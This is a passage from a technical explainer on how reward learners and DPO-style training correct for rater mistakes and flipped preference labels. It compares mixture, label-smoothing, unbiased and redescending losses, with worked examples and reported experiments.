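If some apparent lapses are habits, a uniform lapse rate discounts the wrong choices. Suppose a rater repeats the side of their last click on 10% of trials and otherwise follows Boltzmann noise. The rater then clicks the dangerous rice answer, which is on the right, at a gap of −5. If the previous click was also on the right, there is a 94% chance that habit caused this one, and its pull should be only 0.06. If the previous click was on the left, habit can't be the cause, and the pull should be 0.99. A uniform lapse rate of 10% gives the click a pull of 0.11 in both cases, so it almost ignores the click in the second case, where it is real evidence that the fitted values may be wrong. An analyst can avoid this by adding the previous side to the model, if the database keeps the order of the trials and the position of each answer.

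Spells cause a similar problem. Suppose a rater clicks at random 10% of the time, in spells that last 12 trials on average, and never lapses otherwise. After one random click, the next has a 92% chance of being random too. An analyst who assumes a constant lapse rate puts that chance at 10% and gives the rest of the spell far too much weight. During careful periods, the analyst makes the opposite error. If the analyst could be certain that the rater was paying attention just before and just after a contradictory choice at a gap of −5, the chance that this choice was a lapse would be about 6%. Under a constant rate, the estimate is 89%. Nobody can be that certain from clicks alone, but response times and neighbouring easy questions would help. Letting the flip rate depend on the comparison would not solve this, because the spell depends on when the rater saw the pair, not on what was in it.

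If lapses are rarer when more is at stake, a model with a constant lapse rate attributes too many choices on important questions to lapses, and too few on trivial ones. A rater who picks a dangerous answer is therefore more likely to have meant it than the model implies.

Exploratory choices also contain information, but about a person's uncertainty rather than their current preferences. If a listener who always plays jazz tries an opera one evening, a Boltzmann fit would wrongly treat the choice as evidence that they prefer opera. A lapse model would discard most of the information in the choice, including the evidence that the listener is unsure about opera. The listener's next few choices will show what they learned, but a model that treats each choice separately can't connect those choices to the earlier exploration.

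Runs of lapses also make the lapse rate harder to measure. For the rater with 12-trial spells, consecutive easy questions give such repetitive information that the researcher needs about ten times as many as with independent lapses. If the researcher places one easy question in every 20, the answers are nearly independent, and the researcher needs only about 16% more easy questions than with independent lapses.

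## How do reward learners allow for a known rate of mistakes?

A constant lapse rate is only an approximation, but it is the simplest way to protect a reward learner from careless answers because it adds one parameter to the model.

A reward learner uses recorded comparisons to train a system that behaves as people seem to want. The older approach first fits a reward model, and a chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers that score well. DPO skips the reward model and scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. If $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, the value gap between answers A and B is

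$$d = \kappa\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how close the chatbot has to stay to the copy. (Papers usually call it β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) When A is recorded as the winner, both approaches minimise the loss $L(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$, so they can use the same corrections for mistakes.

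### One random answer in ten

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer uniformly at random 10% of the time. Their reason was that people have a constant chance of making an error, which doesn't fade to zero when one video clip is far better than the other. This is a lapse rate of 10%, or a flip rate of 5%, and it changes the loss to

$$-\log\big(0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05\big)$$

The paper doesn't explain how the 10% figure was chosen. It reports that this change helped in early experiments, as did several others, such as averaging an ensemble of reward predictors. Its ablation tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, covered the ensemble and the regularisation but not the allowance for random answers. The paper therefore doesn't show how much that allowance contributed to its results.

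### Three uses of one flip rate

Later work on chatbots usually starts from a flip rate $f$, which many papers write as ε. There are three common ways to build it into the loss.

The most direct is the exact mixture that Christiano and colleagues used. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the two-option flip formula gives to the record:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log\big[(1-f)\,\sigma(d) + f\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

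Label smoothing instead changes the label. It replaces "A won" with "A won with probability $1-f$" and averages the two ordinary losses:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-f)\,L(d) + f\,L(-d)$$

Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. It resembles the mixture, but it averages the logarithms of two probabilities, while the mixture takes the logarithm of their average. Because the logarithm is concave, the smoothed loss is never smaller than the mixture loss.

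Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived an unbiased correction, which they call robust DPO. They wanted a loss $\ell$ that equals the clean loss on average, whichever answer the rater really preferred:

$$(1-f)\,\ell(d) + f\,\ell(-d) = L(d), \qquad (1-f)\,\ell(-d) + f\,\ell(d) = L(-d)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-f$ and the second by $f$, then subtracting, removes $\ell(-d)$ and leaves

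$$L_{\text{unb}} = \frac{(1-f)\,L(d) - f\,L(-d)}{1-2f}$$

The last two losses become simpler once we notice that $L(-d) = L(d) + d$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = L(d) + f\,d, \qquad L_{\text{unb}} = L(d) - \frac{f}{1-2f}\,d$$

Label smoothing therefore adds a small penalty for confidence to the ordinary loss, while the unbiased correction subtracts a small amount for confidence. The pull of a choice is minus the slope of its loss, so it is $\sigma(-d) - f$ under label smoothing and $\sigma(-d) + f/(1-2f)$ under the unbiased correction. The mixture has the same pull as the lapse model with $\varepsilon = 2f$. The table gives the pulls at a flip rate of 5%.

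| Value gap $d$ of the recorded choice | Plain DPO | Mixture | Label smoothing | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (agrees strongly) | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −0.050 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.556 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.601 | 0.831 | 0.936 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.943 | 1.049 |
| −10 (contradicts strongly) | 0.99995 | 0.0008 | 0.950 | 1.056 |

Only the mixture is redescending, meaning that the pull of a contradictory record falls back toward zero as its gap becomes more negative. At a gap of −5, the mixture cuts that pull to about a ninth of its uncorrected value, while label smoothing cuts it by 5% and the unbiased correction raises it by about 6%. Every gap is zero at the start of DPO training, so the mixture and label smoothing start with the same pull and differ only as the chatbot becomes more confident.

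The unbiased correction gives mistaken records slightly more pull than plain DPO does, but it offsets this by making the correct records pull the other way. Suppose a rater very strongly prefers the correct rice answer, and 100 records of that pair contain exactly five flips. When the fitted gap is as wide as the rater's preference, the 95 correct records have almost no pull under plain DPO, while the five flips each pull the gap down by about 1, so it shrinks. Under the unbiased correction, the correct records each pull the gap up by 0.056 and the flips each pull it down by 1.056. Both totals are 5.28, so the gap stays where it is. The mixture also keeps the gap in place, by giving all 100 records almost no pull. Label smoothing is worse than plain DPO because the correct records also pull the gap down, raising the total downward pull from 5 to 9.5.

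### What each loss guarantees

If the assumed rate is right and each pair has its own gap and many records, the mixture and the unbiased correction both recover the true gap. The mixture is the correct likelihood for flipped data, so in a well-specified model its estimates converge on the true values. Chowdhury and colleagues call the mixture biased because its average loss on noisy labels differs from the clean loss, but this difference does not bias the preferences it yields.

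Label smoothing has no such guarantee. Flipped labels already shrink the reward gaps in a plain fit, and label smoothing shrinks them further, as if the flips had been applied twice. At a flip rate of 5%, true gaps of 6 and 1 become 2.23 and 0.79, compared with 2.90 and 0.89 in a plain fit. Label smoothing does limit overconfidence, however. When a pair has only one label, plain DPO can keep widening the gap forever, but label smoothing stops it at $\log 19$, or 2.94, at this flip rate.

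The unbiased correction has the opposite weakness. Its pull on an agreeing record never falls below 0.056, so a flexible model with one label per pair can lower the loss without limit by widening every gap, including those for flipped records. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by assuming a limit on gap size. In practice, stopping training early has a similar effect.

With such a limit, they prove that the error with randomly flipped labels is at most $1/(1-2f)$ times the error with clean labels, up to constants. Their method therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 1.23 times as many at a flip rate of 5% and 25 times at 40%. The proof that the chatbot will earn nearly the best possible reward also requires a simple class of models and training answers that cover the relevant features well. The bound also grows exponentially with the largest gap the model can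 express, by a factor of about 22,000 at a gap of 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-certain preferences, where slips do the most damage.

The choice of loss matters more when many pairs share the same features. In the earlier example based on Long and Servedio's theorem, a plain fit gave the better answer only a 47% chance on half the pairs, and label smoothing leaves that figure unchanged. The unbiased correction recovers the true weights if there is enough data, even though its loss is convex. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it covers only losses that level off as the model becomes more confident, and this loss keeps falling. Because the loss is convex, fitting a linear model with it can't get stuck at a false peak, as can happen with the mixture.

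The unbiased correction makes the estimates noisier. Before division by $1-2f$, flips give the loss of a single comparison with gap $d$ a variance of $f(1-f)\,d^2$, so one flip on a pair with a gap of 50 adds far more noise than one on a close call. The bonuses from correct records cancel out the flips only on average, and a small sample may contain many more or many fewer flips than average.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

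A wrong rate does different kinds of harm depending on the loss. The table shows the gaps each method would produce with unlimited data if the analyst assumed a flip rate of 5%.

| True gap | Label smoothing, 5% flips | Mixture or unbiased, 5% flips | Label smoothing, no flips | Mixture or unbiased, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 6 | 2.90 | no limit |

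If the labels contain no flips, the mixture and the unbiased correction attribute some errors from ordinary noise to flips, so they overstate every preference. Any true gap above 2.94 is estimated as infinite. Label smoothing understates preferences whether or not there are flips. An analyst who mainly fears an overconfident reward model might accept that loss of accuracy.

In simulations by Luo and colleagues, correcting for flipped labels made the estimated weights less accurate when no labels had been flipped. Plain DPO had a relative error of 0.162, compared with 0.445 for the unbiased correction. The error was 0.311 for a likelihood that the statistician John Copas proposed in 1988, which has the same form as the mixture.

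Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, but they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several rates and checking each fit on comparisons left out of training. This can work even if some of the left-out labels are flipped, because random flips lower a good model's measured accuracy without changing which model scores best. But the best-scoring rate may also compensate for other faults in the model, so it doesn't measure how often raters slip.

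### Tests with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their correction on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, had to continue a review in a positive tone from its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A separate classifier scored the results. They trained on 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with the unbiased correction, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Plain DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99.

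Label smoothing did help with a separately trained reward model. The final scores were 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. But a 40% flip rate is far higher than anything the evidence on human lapses suggests, and writing positive film reviews is an easy task, so we can infer little from these results about a few slips per hundred answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues also used real preferences between chatbot answers, where nobody knows the flip rate. They tried four rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the win rate improved on the starting model by 51.2% with the unbiased correction, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with label smoothing. The comparison slightly favours the unbiased correction, because label smoothing used the rate that had worked best for the unbiased correction. They did not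 test the exact mixture in any of these experiments.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with more realistic flip rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons and gave both corrections the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model scored the resulting answers above those of a chatbot trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so 50% means the two were equally good.

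| Flip rate | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The unbiased correction undid most of the damage at a 10% mistake rate, but less than half of it at 30%. Label smoothing was worse than no correction at every rate, as we would expect from the second round of shrinkage.

The mixture appears only in the researchers' simulations, where they tuned every method on clean data. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the average relative error was 0.632 for plain DPO, 0.406 for the unbiased correction and 0.385 for Copas's likelihood, so the two corrections performed about equally well. Copas's likelihood did better when flips happened only on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5, as they might if raters became careless on easy questions. In that case, the average error in the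 direction of the weights was 0.150 for plain DPO, 0.147 for the unbiased correction and 0.093 for Copas's likelihood, compared with 0.078 for a fit to perfect labels. When the mistakes are flagrant, a redescending loss is clearly better, at least in a simple model with known features. This is less certain for a large chatbot, because its estimated gaps are a less reliable guide to which labels are wrong.

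The unbiased formula is also easy to misapply. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a version of DPO that scores each segment of an answer. As printed, the paper's formula for flipped answers subtracts a share of the loss from the same loss and divides by $1-2f$, which gives back the uncorrected loss. The subtracted term should use the loss with the two answers swapped.

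### Simulated raters who make mistakes

Researchers who train robots from preferences often replace the human rater with a program, so that they know the true reward and can generate thousands of answers at no cost. Early tests used programs that never erred. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with imperfect "teachers". One, called "Mistake", picks the clip that earned more reward but flips 10% of its answers, which equals a lapse rate of 20%, twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed. Another, "Stoc", follows Boltzmann noise. Others skip pairs when neither clip is good, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

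The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer method, PEBBLE, which reuses old experience more efficiently. For the walking tasks, they measured the reward each robot earned as a fraction of what it would earn if trained on the true reward. For the arm tasks, they measured how often the robot succeeded. Both methods did fairly well with teachers whose labels were correct but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

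This result shows the harm from ignoring mistakes, but not whether allowing for them helps. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the learners no information about the teacher's errors, and the plain formula they fitted did not account for the 10% of random answers. They suggest that estimating the teacher's irrationality might help.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses the same two noisy teachers, with Mistake at flip rates of 10% and 15%, and points out that only Mistake corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike. Mistake is also the ideal teacher for the three losses above, because its flips are random in the way they assume. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such teachers as too simple and makes the errors depend on what the clips contain. Many newer methods for robots, including several listed in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*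 (2026), assess each comparison separately instead of using a common rate.

### Slips in demonstrations

People can also teach a system by showing it what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain a demonstration. A typical model applies the Boltzmann formula to every action, and an action's value includes the value of whatever is likely to follow from it.

Even when slips are rare, a long demonstration will probably contain one. If each action has a 1% chance of being a slip, a demonstration of 100 actions has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing none. Throwing away every demonstration with a slip would discard almost two thirds of them, including about 98 good actions in each. A lapse rate for whole demonstrations has the same problem, so the lapse model has to cover single actions, with each possible action treated as one option.

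Suppose someone steers a robot past a wet patch of kitchen floor ten times, avoiding it nine times and slipping onto it once. The robot compares the true hypothesis, that the person wants to avoid the patch, with a reward gap of 10, against the hypothesis that they don't care and cross it half the time. The nine careful passes favour the true hypothesis by about 512 to 1. Without a lapse rate, the single slip counts against it by about 11,000 to 1, so the robot concludes, at odds of about 22 to 1, that the person doesn't mind the wet floor. With a lapse rate of 2%, the ten passes favour the true hypothesis by about 9 to 1.

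A slip in a demonstration changes what happens next, unlike a slip in a list of separate comparisons. If someone steers onto a wet patch and then straight back off, the correction is good evidence that they didn't mean to go there. A model that scores each action separately can use this evidence, because the correction is a new choice in a new situation.

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) assumes that noise is sparse, meaning that most actions are reliable and a few are badly wrong. Its model gives every action its own hidden reliability variable. The prior on these variables favours values near zero, which mean no disturbance, but allows an occasional large one. The model estimates the variables together with the reward, so nobody has to supply a slip rate in advance. However, it has to identify unreliable actions using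 a reward it is still learning.

### A lapse rate for language models

The same kind of model can describe a chatbot's choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games with a scripted partner. In each round, each language model chose a whole number from 0 to 10, such as the number of tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The researchers inferred the weight each one gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment.

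One reward learner uses a choice rule that combines a uniform lapse rate with Boltzmann noise, a tendency to repeat the last action, a chance of planning only one step ahead and a discount on later rounds. It estimates all of these together with the preferences, because the same choice can have different causes. A small contribution, for example, might reflect little weight on the partner's payoff or a failure to plan for later rounds.

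Lapses can make a selfish player look generous. In the shared-fund game, a player who cares only about its own money should contribute nothing, so it can err only upwards. If it picks a number at random 10% of the time, its average contribution is half a token. Allowing for lapses also protects less against a single mistake here than in a comparison of two answers. With 11 actions and a 10% lapse rate, each action has a minimum probability of only 0.9%, so one mistake can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 100, compared with 19 when there are two options.

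The joint model predicted new choices better than models that assumed nearly perfect decisions, but any reasonable allowance for noise should do so, because a nearly perfect player almost never takes a second-best action. Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted lapse rates or test a version that removes only the lapses, so it is unknown how much the lapse rate contributed to the improvement. They also acknowledge that fitting everything together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from errors. To help, they had each model repeat 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, which shows how consistent its choices are.

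### Which questions to ask

Mistakes also affect how many questions a reward learner needs. Suppose a company wants to know a rater's ideal length for an answer, somewhere from 1 to 1,024 words, and can ask whether a given length is too long. If the rater never errs, each question can halve the range, and ten questions are enough because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Each answer then provides one bit of information. With a flip rate of $f$, an answer provides at most

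$$1 + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits, which is 0.71 at a flip rate of 5%. The ten bits now require about $10/0.71$, or 14, questions on average.

| Flip rate | Most an answer can provide | Questions to find one length in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

Ordinary halving can't allow for mistakes, because it never returns to a half it has discarded. If the rater slips on the first of ten questions, the search spends the other nine in the wrong half. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority raises this to 93% but takes 30 questions. Asking twice, and a third time only if the answers differ, gives the same 93% with about 21 questions on average.

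Noisy binary search is more efficient. It starts by giving every length the same probability and asks about the length that splits the total probability in half. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every length that fits the answer by 0.95 and of every other length by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the rater says that 512 words is too long, the lower half of the range now has 95% of the probability, and the next question is about 270 words, instead of the 256 that ordinary binary search would ask about.

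This search can recover from a slip without detecting it. Suppose the rater's ideal is 700 words and the first answer was wrong. Each correct answer after that nearly doubles the probability that the ideal is above 512 words, from 5% to 9.5%, 18%, 34% and 65%, so after four correct answers the search returns to lengths in that range. It usually needs a few more than 14 questions in total, because towards the end one length has most of the probability and no question can split the rest evenly.

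### When to ask again

The same arithmetic shows when a question is worth repeating. If the analyst had no idea which rice answer the rater would prefer, one recorded choice makes the analyst 95% sure. Asking again would then provide only 0.17 bits on average, about a quarter of the 0.71 bits expected from a new, evenly balanced question. But if the analyst was already 95% sure that the rater preferred the correct answer, and the rater is recorded as choosing the dangerous one, the odds return to even and asking again would provide the full 0.71 bits. So a learner that can ask only a limited number of questions should mostly ask new ones and repeat those that led to surprising choices, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences.

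This assumes that errors in the two answers are independent. A rater who is being careless may well click at random again, and one who habitually clicks on the right will repeat the error if the options haven't moved. It is better to repeat the question later, with the sides swapped. A rater who misread the wording may misread it again, in which case the question needs rewriting.

The 14-question figure also depends on every question having the same 5% flip rate. But a rater whose ideal is 700 words will hardly notice the difference between 690 and 710, so the answers become less reliable as the search narrows. The last few bits may take far more questions than the first few, and knowing someone's ideal length to the exact word is rarely worth the extra questions.

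Video clips and chatbot answers don't form an ordered list to search, so learners have to estimate which questions would be useful. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and chose the pairs on which their predictions varied most. Lee and colleagues also describe a method that uses a single predictor and picks the pairs whose predictions are least certain. The two methods can choose very different questions, because a single predictor might give 50% in two cases that several predictors would distinguish. If half the predictors strongly favor A and half strongly favor B, an answer can provide up to 0.71 bits at a flip rate of 5%. If every predictor gives about 50%, an answer provides almost no information.

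Choosing pairs on which the predictors disagree may also help to catch slips. Christiano and colleagues trained each predictor on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, so any given record is missing from about 37% of the samples. An obvious slip should make the predictors trained on it disagree with the others, and the learner is then more likely to ask about similar pairs. But they call their method a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, and that value depends on how often the rater makes mistakes.

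## Can a reward learner find or ignore individual mistakes?

A single answer often contains too little information to show whether it was a mistake. Luo and colleagues proved how well anyone could judge this, even with perfect knowledge of the rater's values. Suppose the true value gap is $d$ and the record is as likely to be flipped as not. The best rule is to call it a flip if it contradicts the true preference. The rule misjudges an unflipped record if ordinary noise made the rater choose the worse answer, and a flipped one if the noise and the flip cancelled out. Either way, the probability of a wrong verdict is

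$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

which is the Boltzmann error rate at that gap.

| True gap | Records misjudged | Expected number in 20,000 | Chance that a contradicting record is a flip, if 5% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 5,379 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 949 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 18 | 98% |

The last column is calculated without assuming that half the records are flipped. At a flip rate of 5% and a gap of 1, a contradicting record is seven times as likely to be an ordinary error as a flip. A flip becomes the more likely explanation only at gaps above $\log 19$, or 2.94.

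To recover every flip among $n$ comparisons, all the gaps have to be slightly larger than $\log n$, which is 9.9 for 20,000 comparisons. If every gap were 9.9, the rule would make one error on average and no errors 37% of the time. At a gap of 12, it would make no errors 88% of the time. Real datasets contain many comparisons with small gaps, and Luo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the gaps stays below some fixed size, the chance of a perfect recovery falls to zero as the dataset grows.

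A learner can still estimate people's values well without identifying which records are flipped. The exact mixture does this, assuming one flip rate for all records. A method that locates mistakes would have other uses, such as cleaning a dataset or spotting a careless rater.

### A penalised shift for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced R3M, which gives each comparison its own correction. It adds a shift $s$ to the gap, so the recorded choice has probability $\sigma(d+s)$. A large enough shift could explain any choice, so R3M charges a penalty of $c$ per unit and minimises

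$$-\log\sigma(d+s) + c\,s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

For a given gap, the best shift is

$$s = \max\big(0,\ \log(1/c-1) - d\big)$$

With $c = 0.5$, the logarithm is zero, so a choice that agrees with the model gets no shift. A choice at a gap of −5 gets a shift of 5, which brings the gap to zero. R3M alternates between computing the shifts and updating the reward model with the shifts held fixed.

The shift caps the pull of any choice at $c$. At $c = 0.5$, a flagrant slip has half the pull it would have under plain Boltzmann noise, but that pull never falls further, so R3M is not redescending. R3M's loss is also still convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

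The limit can also distort the ratio between preference gaps. The earlier rater, who lapses on 10% of choices, has true gaps of 6 and 1, a ratio of 6. With many records of each pair, a plain fit gives 2.90 and 0.89, a ratio of 3.3. R3M with $c = 0.5$ gives 3.56 and 1.35, a ratio of 2.6, which is further from the true ratio.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the share of flips shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. A constant slip rate would violate that condition. Their proof also sets the penalty to $c = 1$ in the units used here. A choice's pull is always less than 1, so at that setting every shift is zero and R3M is a plain Bradley-Terry fit. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that the shifts help.

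Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with programmed raters, one of which got the clearest pairs wrong. When this rater flipped 6% of the labels, a four-legged "ant" trained with R3M earned 92% of the reward it would have earned by training on the true reward, compared with 88% under the plain loss. A running "cheetah" did slightly worse with R3M than with the plain loss, at 90% against 94%. When the rater flipped 25% of the labels, both methods largely failed. The ant earned 26% with R3M and 21% with the plain loss, and the cheetah earned 21% and 9%.

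A simpler approach is to discard the records that fit worst. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) jointly chooses the reward weights and the subset of comparisons they fit best, leaving out a fixed share of the data. Even when no labels are flipped, it discards that share, which then consists of ordinary errors on close calls. This makes the raters look more decisive than they were. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with clean labels, a trimmed fit of this kind had a relative error of 0.722, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO.

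### Predicting mistakes from the comparison

Raters may slip more often on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the exact mixture but predict a separate flip rate for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this rate with a logistic regression on the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the chatbot, and their implicit rewards. The regression uses the average of each quantity over the two answers and the size of the difference, so the prediction doesn't depend on which answer won. Training first warms up the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the chatbot.

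The predicted flip rate determines how much a surprising answer counts. At a gap of −5, a record has a pull of 0.39 if its predicted flip rate is 1%, and 0.02 if it is 20%. Above 50%, the pull changes sign and the record counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method learns the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge quickly if the preferences are right. In practice, it has to learn both from the same choices. Suppose the chatbot overrates long answers and raters keep choosing short ones. The method could correct the chatbot, or it could estimate a high flip rate for pairs of answers that differ a lot in length.

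To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues flipped labels using a rule of the same kind. They scored every pair with a randomly chosen logistic model and flipped the labels of all pairs that scored above a threshold. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked clean test pairs correctly after training. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in Golden HH, one of the two datasets.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, plain DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | Golden HH, plain DPO | Golden HH, FA-DPO |
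|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of labels flipped, answers from the FA-DPO chatbot beat those of the starting model 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for plain DPO. FA-DPO also predicted clearly higher flip rates for flipped records than for intact ones. These gains are large, but the test suits the method because the flips followed a rule based on length, and human slips may not. The rule also seems to have been easy to learn, since FA-DPO did better on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%.

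### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues change the loss instead of estimating a correction for each comparison. If $p = \sigma(d)$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice and $k$ is a positive constant, their Hölder-DPO loss is

$$-(1+k)\,p^{k} + k\,p^{1+k}$$

and differentiating it gives a pull of $k(1+k)\,p^k\,\sigma(-d)^2$. With $k = 2$, their default, the pull is 0.375 at a gap of 0, 0.066 at −2 and 0.0003 at −5, so the loss is redescending.

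Their proof adds a tiny share of flipped records to a clean dataset. The resulting change in the fitted parameters, called the influence function, is proportional to the slope of the loss at the flipped records. Under plain DPO, this slope approaches a nonzero constant as the records contradict the model more strongly. Hölder-DPO multiplies this slope by $p^k$, which goes to zero, so the influence also goes to zero if the gradients of the chatbot's log-probabilities are bounded.

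Fujisawa and colleagues extend this result to large shares of flips by assuming that the flips are in the tail, where a correct model would give them an average $p^k$ close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for obvious slips. With $k = 2$, a flipped record at a true gap of 5 has a $p^k$ of 0.00004. But at a gap of 0.6, typical of Chatbot Arena, it is 0.13.

At $k = 2$, the losses for a choice and for its opposite always add up to −1, with or without this assumption. If a share $f$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is the clean loss multiplied by $1-2f$, minus a constant, so its minimum stays in the same place as long as $f$ is below one half. With enough data, random flips below that rate do no harm, even on close calls.

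However, the loss then also fails to reflect how strong a preference is. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time and the reward gap between A and B can vary independently of other pairs, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if they chose A 99% of the time. This happens because Fujisawa and colleagues replace an integral over all possible records with an average over the observed ones, an approximation they call coarse.

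Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flips, as

$$1 - \bar p\;\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_i p_i^{\,1+k}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. It then flags that share of the records, starting with the lowest $p_i$. The formula is exact if the model gives every correct record a probability of 1 and every flip a probability of 0. But close calls can look like flips. Suppose there are no flips, half the pairs are ties with $p_i = 0.5$, and the other half are so clear that $p_i = 1$. With $k = 2$, the formula then estimates that 17% of the records are flipped.

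In tests on 10,000 pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than plain DPO, label smoothing and the unbiased correction at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but too low at higher rates. When the true rate was 40%, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the records it flagged were flips, so it found about 55% of all flips. Raising $k$ to 6 increased the estimate to 41% and the share of flips found to about 86%, but the share of flagged records that were flips fell to 83%.

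The method also worked with larger models. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 58.0% for plain DPO, and 64.7% with a 12-billion-parameter model, against 60.2%. It located flips almost perfectly on Golden HH, but this is an easy test because a learner can use GPT-4's style to identify which answer should have won.

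### Was it the first loss to redescend?

Fujisawa and colleagues' claim that no existing alignment method is redescending is too broad. Their theorem covers five losses: plain DPO, label smoothing, the unbiased correction, a squared-loss variant called IPO, and Dr. DPO, which is designed for worst-case noise. It leaves out the exact mixture, which Christiano and colleagues were already using in 2017. The mixture is redescending at any flip rate between zero and one half, which follows from the pull that Xu and colleagues derive for it.

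The theorem is right about the first four losses. Under IPO, the influence of a flip even grows without limit. (The paper prints label smoothing with a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the pull has the same limit, $1-f$, either way.)

The argument about Dr. DPO appears to be mistaken. Dr. DPO minimises $-\tau\log$ of the average of $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant. This is equivalent to maximising that average, which gives each record a pull proportional to $p^{1/\tau}\sigma(-d)$, and this pull also goes to zero for strongly contradicting records. The proof reaches a different limit because it divides the weight of each flipped record by an average over flipped records only, whereas the loss averages over the whole dataset.

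### Weights that can discard or reverse an answer

Luo and colleagues give each record a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and model its probability as

$$w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)$$

A weight of $w = 1$ gives plain DPO. At 0.5 the comparison has no effect, and at 0 the learner reverses the recorded preference. In effect, each comparison has its own flip rate of $1-w$.

RW-DPO starts with ordinary DPO training. It then divides the gaps by a measure of their typical spread, because gaps grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more records. Records that agree with the model, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. The method lowers the weight of the others and adds a penalty for each reduction. The penalty stops rising once the weight is low enough, so the weight of a strongly contradicting record can drop to 0. The chatbot then trains on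 the weighted records, and the cycle repeats.

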